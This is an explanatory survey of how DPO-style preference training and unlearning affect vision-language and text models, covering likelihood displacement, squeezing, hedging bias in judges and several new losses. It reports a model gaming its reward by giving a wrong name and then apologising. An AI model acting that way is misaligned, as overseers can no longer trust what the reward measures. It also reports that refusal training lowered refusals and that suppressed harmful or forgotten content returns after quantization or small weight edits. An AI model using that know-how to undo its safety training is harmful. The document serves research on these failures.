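Each DPO update combines ordinary training on the chosen answer with gradient ascent on the rejected one, and multiplies both by the same weight. The gradient ascent therefore penalises every word of the rejected answer, including the correct ones. EFUF, which needs no pairs, has the same problem within each clause. In a pair, however, many of the penalised words also appear in the chosen answer, where training reinforces them.

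Suppose an image shows a fork, the chosen answer is "a fork on the table" and the rejected answer is "a knife on the table". Both answers start with "a", so the upward and downward pushes on that word's probability cancel exactly. Training pushes the probability of "fork" up and that of "knife" down. It also pushes the probability of "on the table" up after "a fork" and down after "a knife".

The backbone represents the two contexts in similar ways and uses the same parameters for both, so an update that makes "on" less likely after "a knife" tends to make it less likely after "a fork" too. At first, the upward push on the word's score after "a fork" and the downward push after "a knife" are about equal. They become unequal during training because each push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the word's probability in that context. If "on" reaches 0.95 after "a fork" and falls to 0.30 after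 "a knife", the upward push is 0.05 and the downward push is 0.70. The penalty can then outweigh the training on the good answer.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers even though the loss falls. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

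Other researchers had attributed the effect to limited model capacity, long answers or interference between training examples. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained three text-only models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. The models learned to give the chosen word through ordinary training before DPO began. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during DPO, averaged over ten prompts.

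| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
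| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability moved to the same answer with different capitalization or a leading space, which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, some of it moved to the opposite answer. Training a model to prefer "yes" to "no" about an object in a photograph should therefore be fairly safe, but training it to prefer one denial to a slightly different one may not be.

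### Why "yes" can gain from a preference for "no"

The earlier calculation for one-word answers changed the scores directly, so only the scores of the chosen and rejected words changed. In a real model, each word's score is the dot product of the word's own vector and a context vector that the backbone computes. A DPO step moves the context vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector, which changes the score of every word whose vector is not perpendicular to that direction.

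In an invented example that shows the effect, each word has one number. "Yes" is +1, "no" is −1 and "never" is −2. The difference between "no" and "never" is −1 − (−2) = +1, so training the model to prefer "no" over "never" moves the context towards "yes". A step of size 1 raises the score of "yes" by 1 but lowers the scores of "no" by 1 and "never" by 2.

| | no | never | yes |
|---|---|---|---|
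| Before the step | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After the step | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The loss has fallen because "no" is now 23 times as likely as "never", up from 8.5 times. But "no" has also become less likely than it was, and "yes" is almost six times as likely as before. The example ignores changes to the words' own vectors, which would make "no" somewhat more likely. Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this result for real vectors. The chosen word loses more probability when its vector is closer to the rejected word's, and the words that gain most have vectors that point in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's.

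For longer answers, their analysis leads to a measure of similarity called the CHES score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the context vectors at every position of the chosen answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. To test the prediction, they ranked the pairs in a public dataset by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The order of the groups matched the size of the fall perfectly, and the groups with the lowest scores made the chosen answers more probable. Counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect. Pairs with high scores often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one, because a longer answer adds more vectors to H⁻.

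### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement can defeat the purpose of training against harmful answers. Razin and colleagues took two text models that already refused most unsafe requests and had each write two answers to every request. A classifier marked each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. If both were of the same kind, a reward model picked the better one. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals.

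After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. This training did not target helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and usefulness cannot explain the result. Most of the bad responses were refusals, and penalising them moved probability towards compliance.

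Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores made refusals more common instead of less. Keeping up to 15% also worked. Adding the ordinary loss on the chosen answers also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. Training only on pairs of two harmful answers lowered the refusal rate too, so the problem was not limited to pairs of two refusals. A developer can avoid both kinds of pair by pairing a refusal with an answer that complies.

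### The squeezing effect

Displacement can come from similarity between the answers, or from penalising an answer that the model was already unlikely to give. In the fork example, a late gradient ascent step against "knife" mainly raised the probability of "fork", which was already the most probable word. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They proved for a simple classifier that penalising one option always raises the probability of the most likely of the others. The remaining options tend to become less probable, especially when the penalised option was improbable and the model was already confident.

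This is common in DPO because people or other models often write both answers in a pair. The trained model may give both answers a low probability. Probability then shifts to the wording the model was already most likely to produce, which appears in neither answer.

Ren and Sutherland tracked this in text models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Besides the chosen and rejected answers, they measured rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and random sentences. All of them became less probable during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they looked at the model's most probable next word at each position of the chosen answer. The log-probability of these words, summed over the answer, rose on average from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Ordinary training had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers only from −130 to −90. The most probable words need not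 form a good answer, and a model that gives them too much probability may start to repeat itself.

As a remedy, they trained the model on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that the later penalty would fall on answers the model was likely to give. With ChatGPT as the judge, this model's answers beat the standard version's 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 47% and 60%. The advantage shrank after six passes. If the rejected answers were harmful, this remedy would first teach the model the behaviour that DPO is supposed to remove. The experiment did not test that risk.

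Later work has found squeezing beyond DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning and proposes a score that identifies harmful tokens before an update. *SPS* (2026) reports that squeezing makes the outputs of reinforcement-trained language models less varied. Several variants of DPO try to prevent squeezing by weakening the penalty. *MaPPO* (2025) uses prior knowledge about the answers to do this, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the penalty on rejected answers that are already very improbable.

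### ACPO and the balance between the two pushes

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*ACPO*, 2026) studied the problem in VLMs. They argue that the chosen and rejected answers about an image share many correct words, such as the names of visible objects. If training makes those words less probable, the model may rely on what usually appears in text and mention objects that aren't in the image.

Their method scales only the rejected half of the DPO loss. Write r for the DPO reward of an answer, which is β times the change in its log-probability since training began. The loss is

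−log σ(r(y⁺) − α · r(y))

where y⁺ is the chosen answer and y the rejected one. DPO is the case α = 1. ACPO recalculates α for each batch as

α = (r(y⁺) − δ · L) / r(y)

where L is the total number of tokens in both answers and δ is 0.1. The product δ · L is a target for the gap between the rewards, and it grows with length because longer answers accumulate larger rewards. While the gap is below the target, α stays near 1. Once the gap exceeds it, α shrinks. In the experiments it could not leave the range from 0.3 to 0.95.

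Suppose both answers have 20 tokens, so the target is 4. If the chosen reward is 1 and the rejected reward is −6, the gap is 7 and α is (1 − 4)/(−6) = 0.5. The rejected answer now gets half as strong a push as the chosen one.

Huang and colleagues describe this as easing the penalty, which is true only relative to the push on the chosen answer. Both pushes are also multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the quantity inside σ grows. That quantity would be 7 under DPO, for a weight of 0.0009, and is 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 under ACPO, for a weight of 0.018. At these values, ACPO therefore pushes the chosen answer up about 20 times as hard as DPO does, and the rejected answer down about 10 times as hard. It keeps training for longer, with a better balance between the two. The target is also stricter than the paper suggests. The paper presents δ = 0.1 as a gain of 0.1 in log-probability per token, but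 the reward already includes the factor β = 0.1, so the required gain is 1.

### Training InternVL3 with 320,000 private pairs

The training data consisted of about 320,000 pairs that the researchers' company, SenseTime, has not released. They came from three sources:

- For descriptions, GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers. The model being trained wrote the rejected ones, either from the image or by continuing the opening of the chosen answer with or without the image.
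- For multiple-choice questions and reading text in images, the researchers sampled at least 32 answers per question and sorted them by correctness.
- For formatting, they paired answers that followed an instruction, such as to use a certain notation, with answers that did not.

They trained the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3-Instruct, an open VLM with no earlier preference training. Only the backbone changed. For comparison, they trained the same models with DPO and four of its variants. IPO limits how far the gap can grow, SimPO averages log-probabilities over length and uses no frozen copy, β-DPO adjusts β for each batch, and DPO-Shift makes a fixed adjustment to the loss. The table shows the POPE scores.

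| Training | InternVL3-14B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| DPO | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| IPO | 88.7 | 85.6 |
| SimPO | 87.8 | 83.3 |
| β-DPO | 87.2 | 80.0 |
| DPO-Shift | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| ACPO | 89.2 | 89.3 |

DPO lowered both models' scores on a test of the fault it was supposed to correct. ACPO raised both scores, but only by 0.5 to 0.7 points over no preference training. On the larger model, the much simpler DPO-Shift came within 0.2 points of ACPO. ACPO's benefit was clearer on instruction following. On MM-IFEval, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.48 before preference training, 0.50 after DPO and 0.57 after ACPO.

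An ablation on the larger model supports the scaling. With α fixed at 1, the POPE score was 86.9, the same as with DPO. Replacing the length-based target with a constant gave a POPE score of 88.5 and also lowered the MMBench score from 0.830 to 0.808.

### A decline from a peak

The evidence that displacement caused DPO's lower score is weaker. The next table gives approximate rewards at the end of training.

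| Training | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +2 | −25 | 27 |
| ACPO | +10 | −20 | 30 |

Under DPO, the chosen reward rose early in training and declined after about step 1,000, but stayed above zero. The reward is measured relative to the model's frozen starting copy, so a positive value means that the chosen answers were still more probable than before training. With β = 0.1, a reward of +2 corresponds to a gain of 20 in log-probability. Huang and colleagues call this decline from the peak likelihood displacement, but it does not meet Razin and colleagues' definition of the term.

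DPO may still have done damage that an average over whole answers hides. It could have made a few words that matter for the image less probable while making GPT-4o's phrasing more probable. Rewards for individual words would show whether this happened, but the paper instead gives a case study. In it, the DPO model's attention to the image fell as its answer got longer, while the ACPO model's attention fell less. Gemini also judged ACPO's answers better than those of every other method, but its criterion was how closely they matched the chosen answers, which favours a method that keeps those answers probable.

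### Weakening the push from easy bad answers

DPO's own weight offers little protection against squeezing, because it measures how far the answers have moved since training began. A rejected answer that was already improbable at the start still gets the full initial push. Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, therefore use the answer's current probability. Their method, CW-DPO, multiplies the rejected half of the loss by

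w = σ((ℓ − ℓ₀)/τ)

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the rejected answer's tokens, and ℓ₀ and τ are settings. If ℓ₀ is −3 and τ is 1, an answer whose typical token has a probability of 5% gets a weight of 0.5. If the typical token has a probability of 0.25%, the weight is about 0.05. ACPO would treat both answers alike if their rewards and lengths were the same.

Before this stage, CW-DPO trains the model on good answers with a mild constraint on bad ones. The paper describes the constraint as a way to keep bad answers from becoming too improbable, but the formula does the opposite. It adds a bounded penalty when the average log-probability of the bad answers rises above a limit, and no penalty below it.

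The experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, much larger than the models in most studies of bad responses. GPT-4o made the rejected captions by changing small details of good ones. CIDEr measures how closely captions match those written by people, and MMMU tests models on college-level questions about images. The last four rows each show results for the full method with one part removed or replaced.

| Training | CIDEr on COCO | MMMU |
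|---|---|---|
| None | 128.8 | 70.2% |
| Supervised | 136.5 | 71.8% |
| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1% |
| CW-DPO | 142.6 | 74.6% |
| Without the preference stage | 140.7 | 72.9% |
| Without the penalty in the first stage | 138.9 | 72.8% |
| With a fixed weight instead of w | 141.5 | 73.6% |
| With the easiest bad answers included | 137.4 | 73.4% |

The adaptive weight adds only about one point on each test. The first-stage penalty adds more, and so does leaving out bad answers to which the model already assigns very low probability. The gain from leaving out those answers is good evidence for the squeezing theory, and it suggests that filtering the data is an easier fix than a new loss.

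In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues measured squeezing directly. DPO often gave the most probable token more than 80% of the probability, compared with 50% to 60% under CW-DPO. DPO also made the model overconfident. The average mismatch between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.25 under DPO but stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 under CW-DPO. CIDEr does not count invented objects, so the captioning results do not measure how far CW-DPO reduces them.

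### LeanPO and the choice of pairs

A video model provides clearer evidence of displacement in models that process images. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LeanPO*, trained LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B with DPO and found that the rewards of both the chosen and rejected answers fell sharply. Rewards start at zero, so the chosen answers became less probable than before training. The rewards fell more steeply than in a text-only Llama 3 model. They suggest this may be because video demands more of a model's capacity, but they compared only one model of each kind, with different training data, so other causes are possible.

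LeanPO changes both the loss and the pairs. Its reward is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens under the current model, without using a frozen copy of the model. To make a chosen answer, the model receives the correct answer as a hint, responds in its own words and revises the response. To make a rejected answer, it responds to a distorted version of the video without the hint. The chosen answer is therefore more accurate and more natural for the model. The dataset's reference answers were accurate but had very low probability under the model.

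The experiments make it possible to separate the two changes. Video-MME is a multiple-choice test, and DREAM-1K scores detailed descriptions of videos.

| Loss | Pairs | Video-MME | DREAM-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 38.8 | 23.3 |
| DPO | existing dataset | 41.4 | 19.0 |
| DPO | LeanPO's | 42.4 | 26.3 |
| LeanPO | existing dataset | 41.5 | not reported |
| LeanPO | LeanPO's | 43.6 | 26.5 |

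On the existing pairs, LeanPO's loss scored almost the same as DPO. The new pairs improved results with both losses. DPO had made descriptions worse with the existing pairs, but with the new ones it improved them nearly as much as LeanPO did. LeanPO's loss added 1.2 points on Video-MME only when used with the new pairs, and some of that gain came from a correction for mislabelled pairs. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Video-MME rose from 58.9 to 59.8 with DPO on existing pairs and to 61.7 with LeanPO, but that test changed both the loss and the pairs.

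### Length and style

DPO lowers the probability of whatever distinguishes the rejected answers from the chosen ones, whether or not that difference made them wrong. Suppose an image shows four planes, the chosen answer gives the correct number in a short sentence, and the rejected answer gives the wrong number in a long sentence about white trails in the sky. Training can reduce the loss by teaching the model to count or, more easily, to prefer short sentences.

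Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, found large differences of this kind between the good and bad answers in four existing datasets. Turning one answer into the other took 30 to 97 word edits on average, and the lengths differed by 15 to 27 tokens. For their own dataset of 30,000 pairs, they had GPT-4o write each bad answer by taking a correct one and changing only the words that mattered for the question, such as "four" to "six". The answers in these pairs were 6 edits apart on average, and their lengths differed by 3 tokens. The researchers also balanced "yes" and "no" among the correct answers to yes/no questions.

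They then tracked how often the model gave the chosen answer a higher reward than the rejected one during training. This share rose more slowly on the new pairs than on POVID, an earlier dataset whose rejected answers came from GPT-4V. On POVID it quickly reached 100%, which suggests that the model had found an easy cue. In another dataset, SIMA, about 20% of the pairs contained two identical answers. The model learns nothing from these pairs because the two halves of the DPO update cancel.

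Comparing training on pairs of chosen and rejected answers with supervised training on the same chosen answers alone shows what the rejected answers add. LLaVA-in-the-Wild tests open-ended answers, CV-Bench tests counting and spatial reasoning, and NaturalBench uses paired images and questions that are hard to answer without looking carefully at the images.

| Model | Training | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | CV-Bench | POPE | NaturalBench |
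|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 64.8 | 62.1 | 85.9 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Supervised | 64.0 | 59.5 | 83.1 | 12.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 76.2 | 62.9 | 85.4 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 101.4 | 80.1 | 86.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Supervised | 80.2 | 69.4 | 82.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DPO | 101.5 | 81.1 | 86.9 | 32.8 |

Supervised training made both models worse on every test, while DPO improved most scores. One likely reason is that the chosen answers came from LLaVA's original training data. Supervised training teaches a model to copy their style, which is worse than a newer model's own. In DPO, both answers have that style, so training does little to reinforce it and mostly teaches the factual difference. However, DPO's gains on Qwen2.5-VL were small, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score fell slightly.

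The models also answered "yes" less often on NaturalBench, where the original models had overused it. Some overcorrected and answered "no" more often than "yes", most noticeably the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA.

These results seem to conflict with Razin and colleagues' advice to use clearly different answers. VaPR's answers are almost identical, which should increase displacement. But the number of edits did not predict displacement in Razin and colleagues' tests, and VaPR's closely matched lengths avoid one of the features that raised the CHES score. Similar rejected answers are also more probable under the starting model, which should reduce squeezing. The improved benchmark scores don't measure whether the chosen answers became less probable. If those answers did, the lost probability must have gone mostly to other good answers. The two studies also used different kinds of pairs. VaPR's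 "four planes" and "six planes" are nearly the same text but only one is true, while Razin and colleagues' pairs included two acceptable refusals of the same request.

### Hedging

The judge that labels the answers can also introduce differences between the good and bad ones. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues took 96 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B and, without changing the claims, added hedging, such as "there appears to be" in place of "there is", and phrases about relying on the image. Three language models used as judges (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5) all scored the altered answers higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on averages between 2.1 and 2.4, and marked one to three fewer of them as hallucinated.

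The same preference appears in training data. In VLFeedback, a large set of answer pairs labeled by such judges, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones. After DPO on these pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B hedged 2.3 times as often as before and used "seems to be" 4.1 times as often. Training amplified a difference in wording that has nothing to do with the image. "There appears to be a clock" is still false if there is no clock, but a reader or a judge may judge it less harshly.

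Careful answers may both hedge more and contain fewer errors, so the ratio in the training data does not prove that the judges chose answers because of hedging. The experiment with altered answers is better evidence because it changed only the wording. Some of the improvement that other studies report from language-model judges could therefore reflect a more cautious style.

Liang and colleagues propose labelling the pairs without a judge. They train a small network to split the VLM's internal vectors into features that respond only to images, only to text, or to both. They score each answer by the share of its image-and-text features that the image also activates. Hedging mostly activates text-only features, so it should have little effect on the score. DPO on these labels reduced hallucinations more than DPO on a judge's labels across three models and three benchmarks, using the same candidate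 answers and training settings.

### Bad answers written without the image

If a model invents objects out of habits of language, it can supply the bad answers itself when run without the image. Asked to continue "a plate with a knife and", it will probably write "fork" whatever the photograph shows. Shin tested this idea in *BTS* (November 2026) with a method called PAPO. The chosen answer came from a dataset, and the rejected answer was what LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote without seeing the image. Shin dropped a pair if the rejected answer matched or contained the correct one. PAPO is otherwise DPO, with extra weight on rejected words that the model predicts confidently without the image and whose probability changes little when the image is added.

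POPE accuracy fell on two of the three settings, and the change in CHAIR was not significant. The extra weight had no measurable effect, which is unsurprising because it averaged only 1.03, compared with 1 in ordinary DPO.

Shin reports this as a negative result, and the other studies suggest two possible reasons. Given the image, the model may already assign low probability to many of the blind answers, so the penalty would mainly concentrate probability on the wording it already ranks as most likely. The answers in a pair also come from different sources, so they can differ in length and phrasing as well as in truth. Part of ACPO's data reduces this second problem. The model was given the opening of the chosen answer and continued it without the image, so the two answers share that opening. But the ACPO ablations changed only the loss, so they do not show whether pairs of this kind work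 better.

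## Whether suppressed behaviour is removed or only made less likely

A model that rarely gives a bad response may still be able to produce it. Suppose a VLM no longer explains which cleaning products to mix to make a poisonous gas. It may have lost that knowledge, or it may still have it and answer differently. The harmful-answer rate could be the same in both cases. The training loss could be too, because unlikelihood, gradient ascent, NPO and DPO depend only on the probabilities of particular responses to particular questions, not on what the model's internal vectors contain. A retain loss makes it more likely that the model still has the knowledge, because it favours small changes to the model.

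To judge whether content has been removed, comparing the model with one that never learned it is more useful than requiring a probability of zero, because softmax gives every token some probability. Even a model that has never seen a particular ten-digit telephone number could write it by chance, about once in ten billion attempts. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that tests with ordinary prompts may overestimate how much a VLM has forgotten, and researchers have often recovered "forgotten" content from models that passed such tests.

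### What DPO changes inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 medium, a small text-only model, before and after DPO. They focused on its neurons. Each neuron i has a key vector k_i, which determines when it activates, and a value vector v_i, which it adds to the model's running calculation. If x is the vector that reaches a layer, the layer's neurons add

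f(x · k_1) v_1 + f(x · k_2) v_2 + …

where f is close to zero for most negative inputs. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal vectors, then found the 128 value vectors closest to the direction it used. Many of these made swear words or insults more likely.

For DPO, Lee and colleagues paired ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences with toxic ones. Training lowered the model's average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. The toxic value vectors hardly changed, but their neurons activated less. Suppose that before training, the product x · k of a toxic neuron's input x and key k is 2. If changes in earlier layers move x so that the product becomes −0.1, the neuron adds almost nothing, although its key and value have not changed. Lee and colleagues found that many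 small changes in earlier layers together produced such a shift.

Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, so training barely changed its direction. This is weak evidence that the toxic behaviour survived, because the same small changes halved the toxicity score. A small direct edit to the trained model brought the score back to 0.458, which is stronger evidence.

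Later the same year, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, showed that this explanation was incomplete. In the original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts reduced toxicity and the rest increased it. But the value vectors again stayed almost the same, so both studies suggest that DPO changes how the model uses its existing components without deleting them.

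### Rounding the weights

Developers often round a model's weights to lower precision, a process called quantization, to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning. They tested gradient ascent and NPO, with and without a retain loss, on text-only models trained on news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With a retain loss, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

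The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text. The last column gives the models' scores before rounding for answers about related material they were meant to remember.

| Model | Match, full precision | Match, 8-bit | Match, 4-bit | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 | 74.5 |
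| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, ordinary retain loss | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 |
| Gradient ascent, KL retain loss | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO, ordinary retain loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 |
| NPO, KL retain loss | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 |

The model that had never seen the novels did not improve after rounding, so the recovered text must have come from information still in the unlearned models. Gradient ascent alone appears to pass the test only because it also destroyed the model's other knowledge.

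The cause is that unlearning changes the weights very little. Rounding to N bits replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of a step size

Δ = (largest absolute weight) / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 200, the rounding step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight by 1. If the weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, the change has a 4% chance of affecting its 4-bit value and a 64% chance of affecting its 8-bit value. At 4 bits, most weights therefore round to the same values as they would have without unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) gives a similar explanation.

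Larger updates should survive rounding better, but they also damage the model more. Zhang and colleagues tried a higher learning rate on only the parts of the model most relevant to the forgotten text. For NPO with the ordinary retain loss, the match after 4-bit rounding fell from 66.0 to 0.0. With gradient ascent and the same retain loss, it fell from 17.9 to 0.0, but the model's score on a general test of facts also dropped from 6.7 to 0.0.

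A newer loss seems to hold up better under 4-bit rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* reports that rounding raised the match for news articles by only 4.7 points, to 5.8, and left the match for the novels below 1. The score for knowledge of the news articles rose more, by 9.4 points to 28.8. These experiments all used text-only models. The same rounding arithmetic applies to a VLM's weights, but the results do not show how much suppressed content would return in a VLM.

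### Changing the vision encoder

A VLM might also stop naming an object that it still recognises. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, argue that training the language side produces this superficial forgetting. The model avoids the word, but the encoder still represents the object, and the model may confirm its presence when asked directly. They also argue that suppressing a name without offering a suitable alternative makes the model name something that is not in the image.

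The HFRU method usually trains only the vision side of the model, in two stages. First, the original model describes a photograph and a program replaces the name to be forgotten, so that "a dog's face" might become "a rabbit's face". Training on these false descriptions weakens the link between the image and the original word. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes five answers to each question and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. An answer loses points each time it uses the forbidden word or a synonym, and gains points for a broader term such as "animal". For images the model should still recognise, an answer earns a point for including a correct name.

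Jia and colleagues tested two tasks. In one, the model had to forget dogs and elephants but still recognise five other categories. In the other, it had to forget three public figures, including the football manager Alex Ferguson, and still recognise seven others. They used three kinds of question:

- the original question, such as "What's the name of the person in this image?";
- a reworded version;
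- a yes/no question that named the correct object or person.

HFRU was compared with eight other methods. Six of these, including gradient ascent, NPO and its variant SimNPO, came from work on text models and were used to train the vision and language parts together. The other two were designed for VLMs. One, SAUCE, suppresses internal features linked to the unwanted concept.

The table gives results for faces with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. For the people the model was meant to forget, an answer counts as avoided if it does not contain the name or, on the yes/no question, is anything but "yes". For the other seven people, an answer counts as correct if it contains the name or, on the yes/no question, is "yes". The last column is the share of answers that confidently gave a wrong name for one of the people to forget, as classified by another language model.

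| Training | Avoided, original | Avoided, reworded | Avoided, yes/no | Others correct, original | Others correct, yes/no | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 17.7% | 1.3% | 80.6% | 99.3% | 3.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 100.0% | 91.7% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| NPO | 98.7% | 38.7% | 1.3% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| SimNPO | 95.0% | 99.7% | 35.3% | 4.6% | 83.6% | 100.0% |
| SAUCE | 93.7% | 94.3% | 92.0% | 70.6% | 70.6% | 20.7% |
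| HFRU, first stage only | 99.7% | 99.3% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 75.1% | 86.7% |
| HFRU, second stage only | 99.7% | 99.3% | 50.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Full HFRU | 99.7% | 99.7% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 1.3% |

Gradient ascent and NPO almost stopped the model from naming anyone in response to the original question. But after NPO, the model still named the people it was meant to forget in about 61% of answers to the reworded question, and after either method it nearly always said "yes" when a question supplied the name. Only full HFRU did well on every measure. With it, the model's average score on four general benchmarks also barely changed, going from 59.9 before training to 60.5 after.

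The results for animals show that forgetting can depend heavily on how a request is worded. After gradient ascent, the model never mentioned dogs or elephants when asked to describe an image, but it avoided them only 17.5% of the time when asked to write a detailed caption. HFRU avoided them at least 99% of the time with all three kinds of question, and nearly as often on sketches, a style that was not in its training data.

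### Evidence that the encoder changed

The correct answer in the yes/no test was always "yes", so a model that agreed with everything would appear to recognise everyone. The untrained model named the three public figures in about 78% of answers to the original question but answered "yes" 98.7% of the time in the yes/no test. Some of those "yes" answers may reflect a tendency to agree. Questions with a wrong name would have helped to separate recognition from agreement.

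HFRU's own result is harder to explain this way. HFRU changed only the vision side of Qwen2.5-VL, which does not process the question. The trained model nearly always accepted the correct name for the seven people it was meant to still recognise and rejected it for the other three, so the difference must have come from how it processed their photographs.

Training all the parameters with the same two stages made the model forget much less on yes/no questions, which supports the choice to train only the vision side. But Jia and colleagues did not report a version that trained only the language side, so their experiments do not directly test the claim that such training produces superficial forgetting.

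In another test, an image generator turned the model's final internal vectors into pictures. The pictures changed after HFRU but mostly stayed the same after the other methods. This suggests that HFRU removed information from the vectors, but they might still hold it in a form the generator cannot decode.

Even if HFRU removes the ability to recognise a face, it leaves the backbone's knowledge intact. The Qwen2.5-VL model would still answer a typed question about Alex Ferguson as before, just as LLaVA's answers to typed harmful requests stayed the same when Balaji and colleagues trained only its encoder. Although HFRU changes different parameters, its reward is still based on the words in the model's answers and does not measure whether any information has been removed.

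### Hallucinations caused by unlearning

Jia and colleagues' results also show that unlearning can make a model state falsehoods. SimNPO raised the share of confident wrong names from 3.7% to 100%. HFRU's first stage raised it to 86.7%, which is unsurprising because that stage trains the model on false names.

The reward for a broader term is meant to prevent this. In the animal task, each use of a forbidden word costs 0.3 points and a broader term earns 0.5. Suppose the model writes three answers to a photograph of a dog:

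| Answer | Penalty only | Penalty and broader-term reward |
|---|---|---|
| a dog on the grass | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| a rabbit on the grass | 0 | 0 |
| an animal on the grass | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | −0.1 | 0.07 |

With the penalty alone, "rabbit" and "animal" both score above average, so training encourages them equally. Adding the reward lowers the score for "rabbit" to below average, so training discourages it. Removing this reward from HFRU raised the share of wrong animals from 0.3% to 27.0% and the share of wrong names from 1.3% to 99.7%. Removing the penalty instead reduced avoidance on the yes/no face questions from 96.3% to 51.0%.

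Jia and colleagues prove that the added reward reduces hallucination under certain conditions. One condition is that a hallucinated answer never contains the rewarded broader term, but a real model can violate this condition. In the face task, the model was rewarded for saying "sorry", which was meant to encourage it to admit that it could not identify the person. When trained with only the second stage, the newer Qwen3-VL-4B learned to give a wrong name, correct itself and then apologise. It gave confident wrong names in 58.3% of answers.

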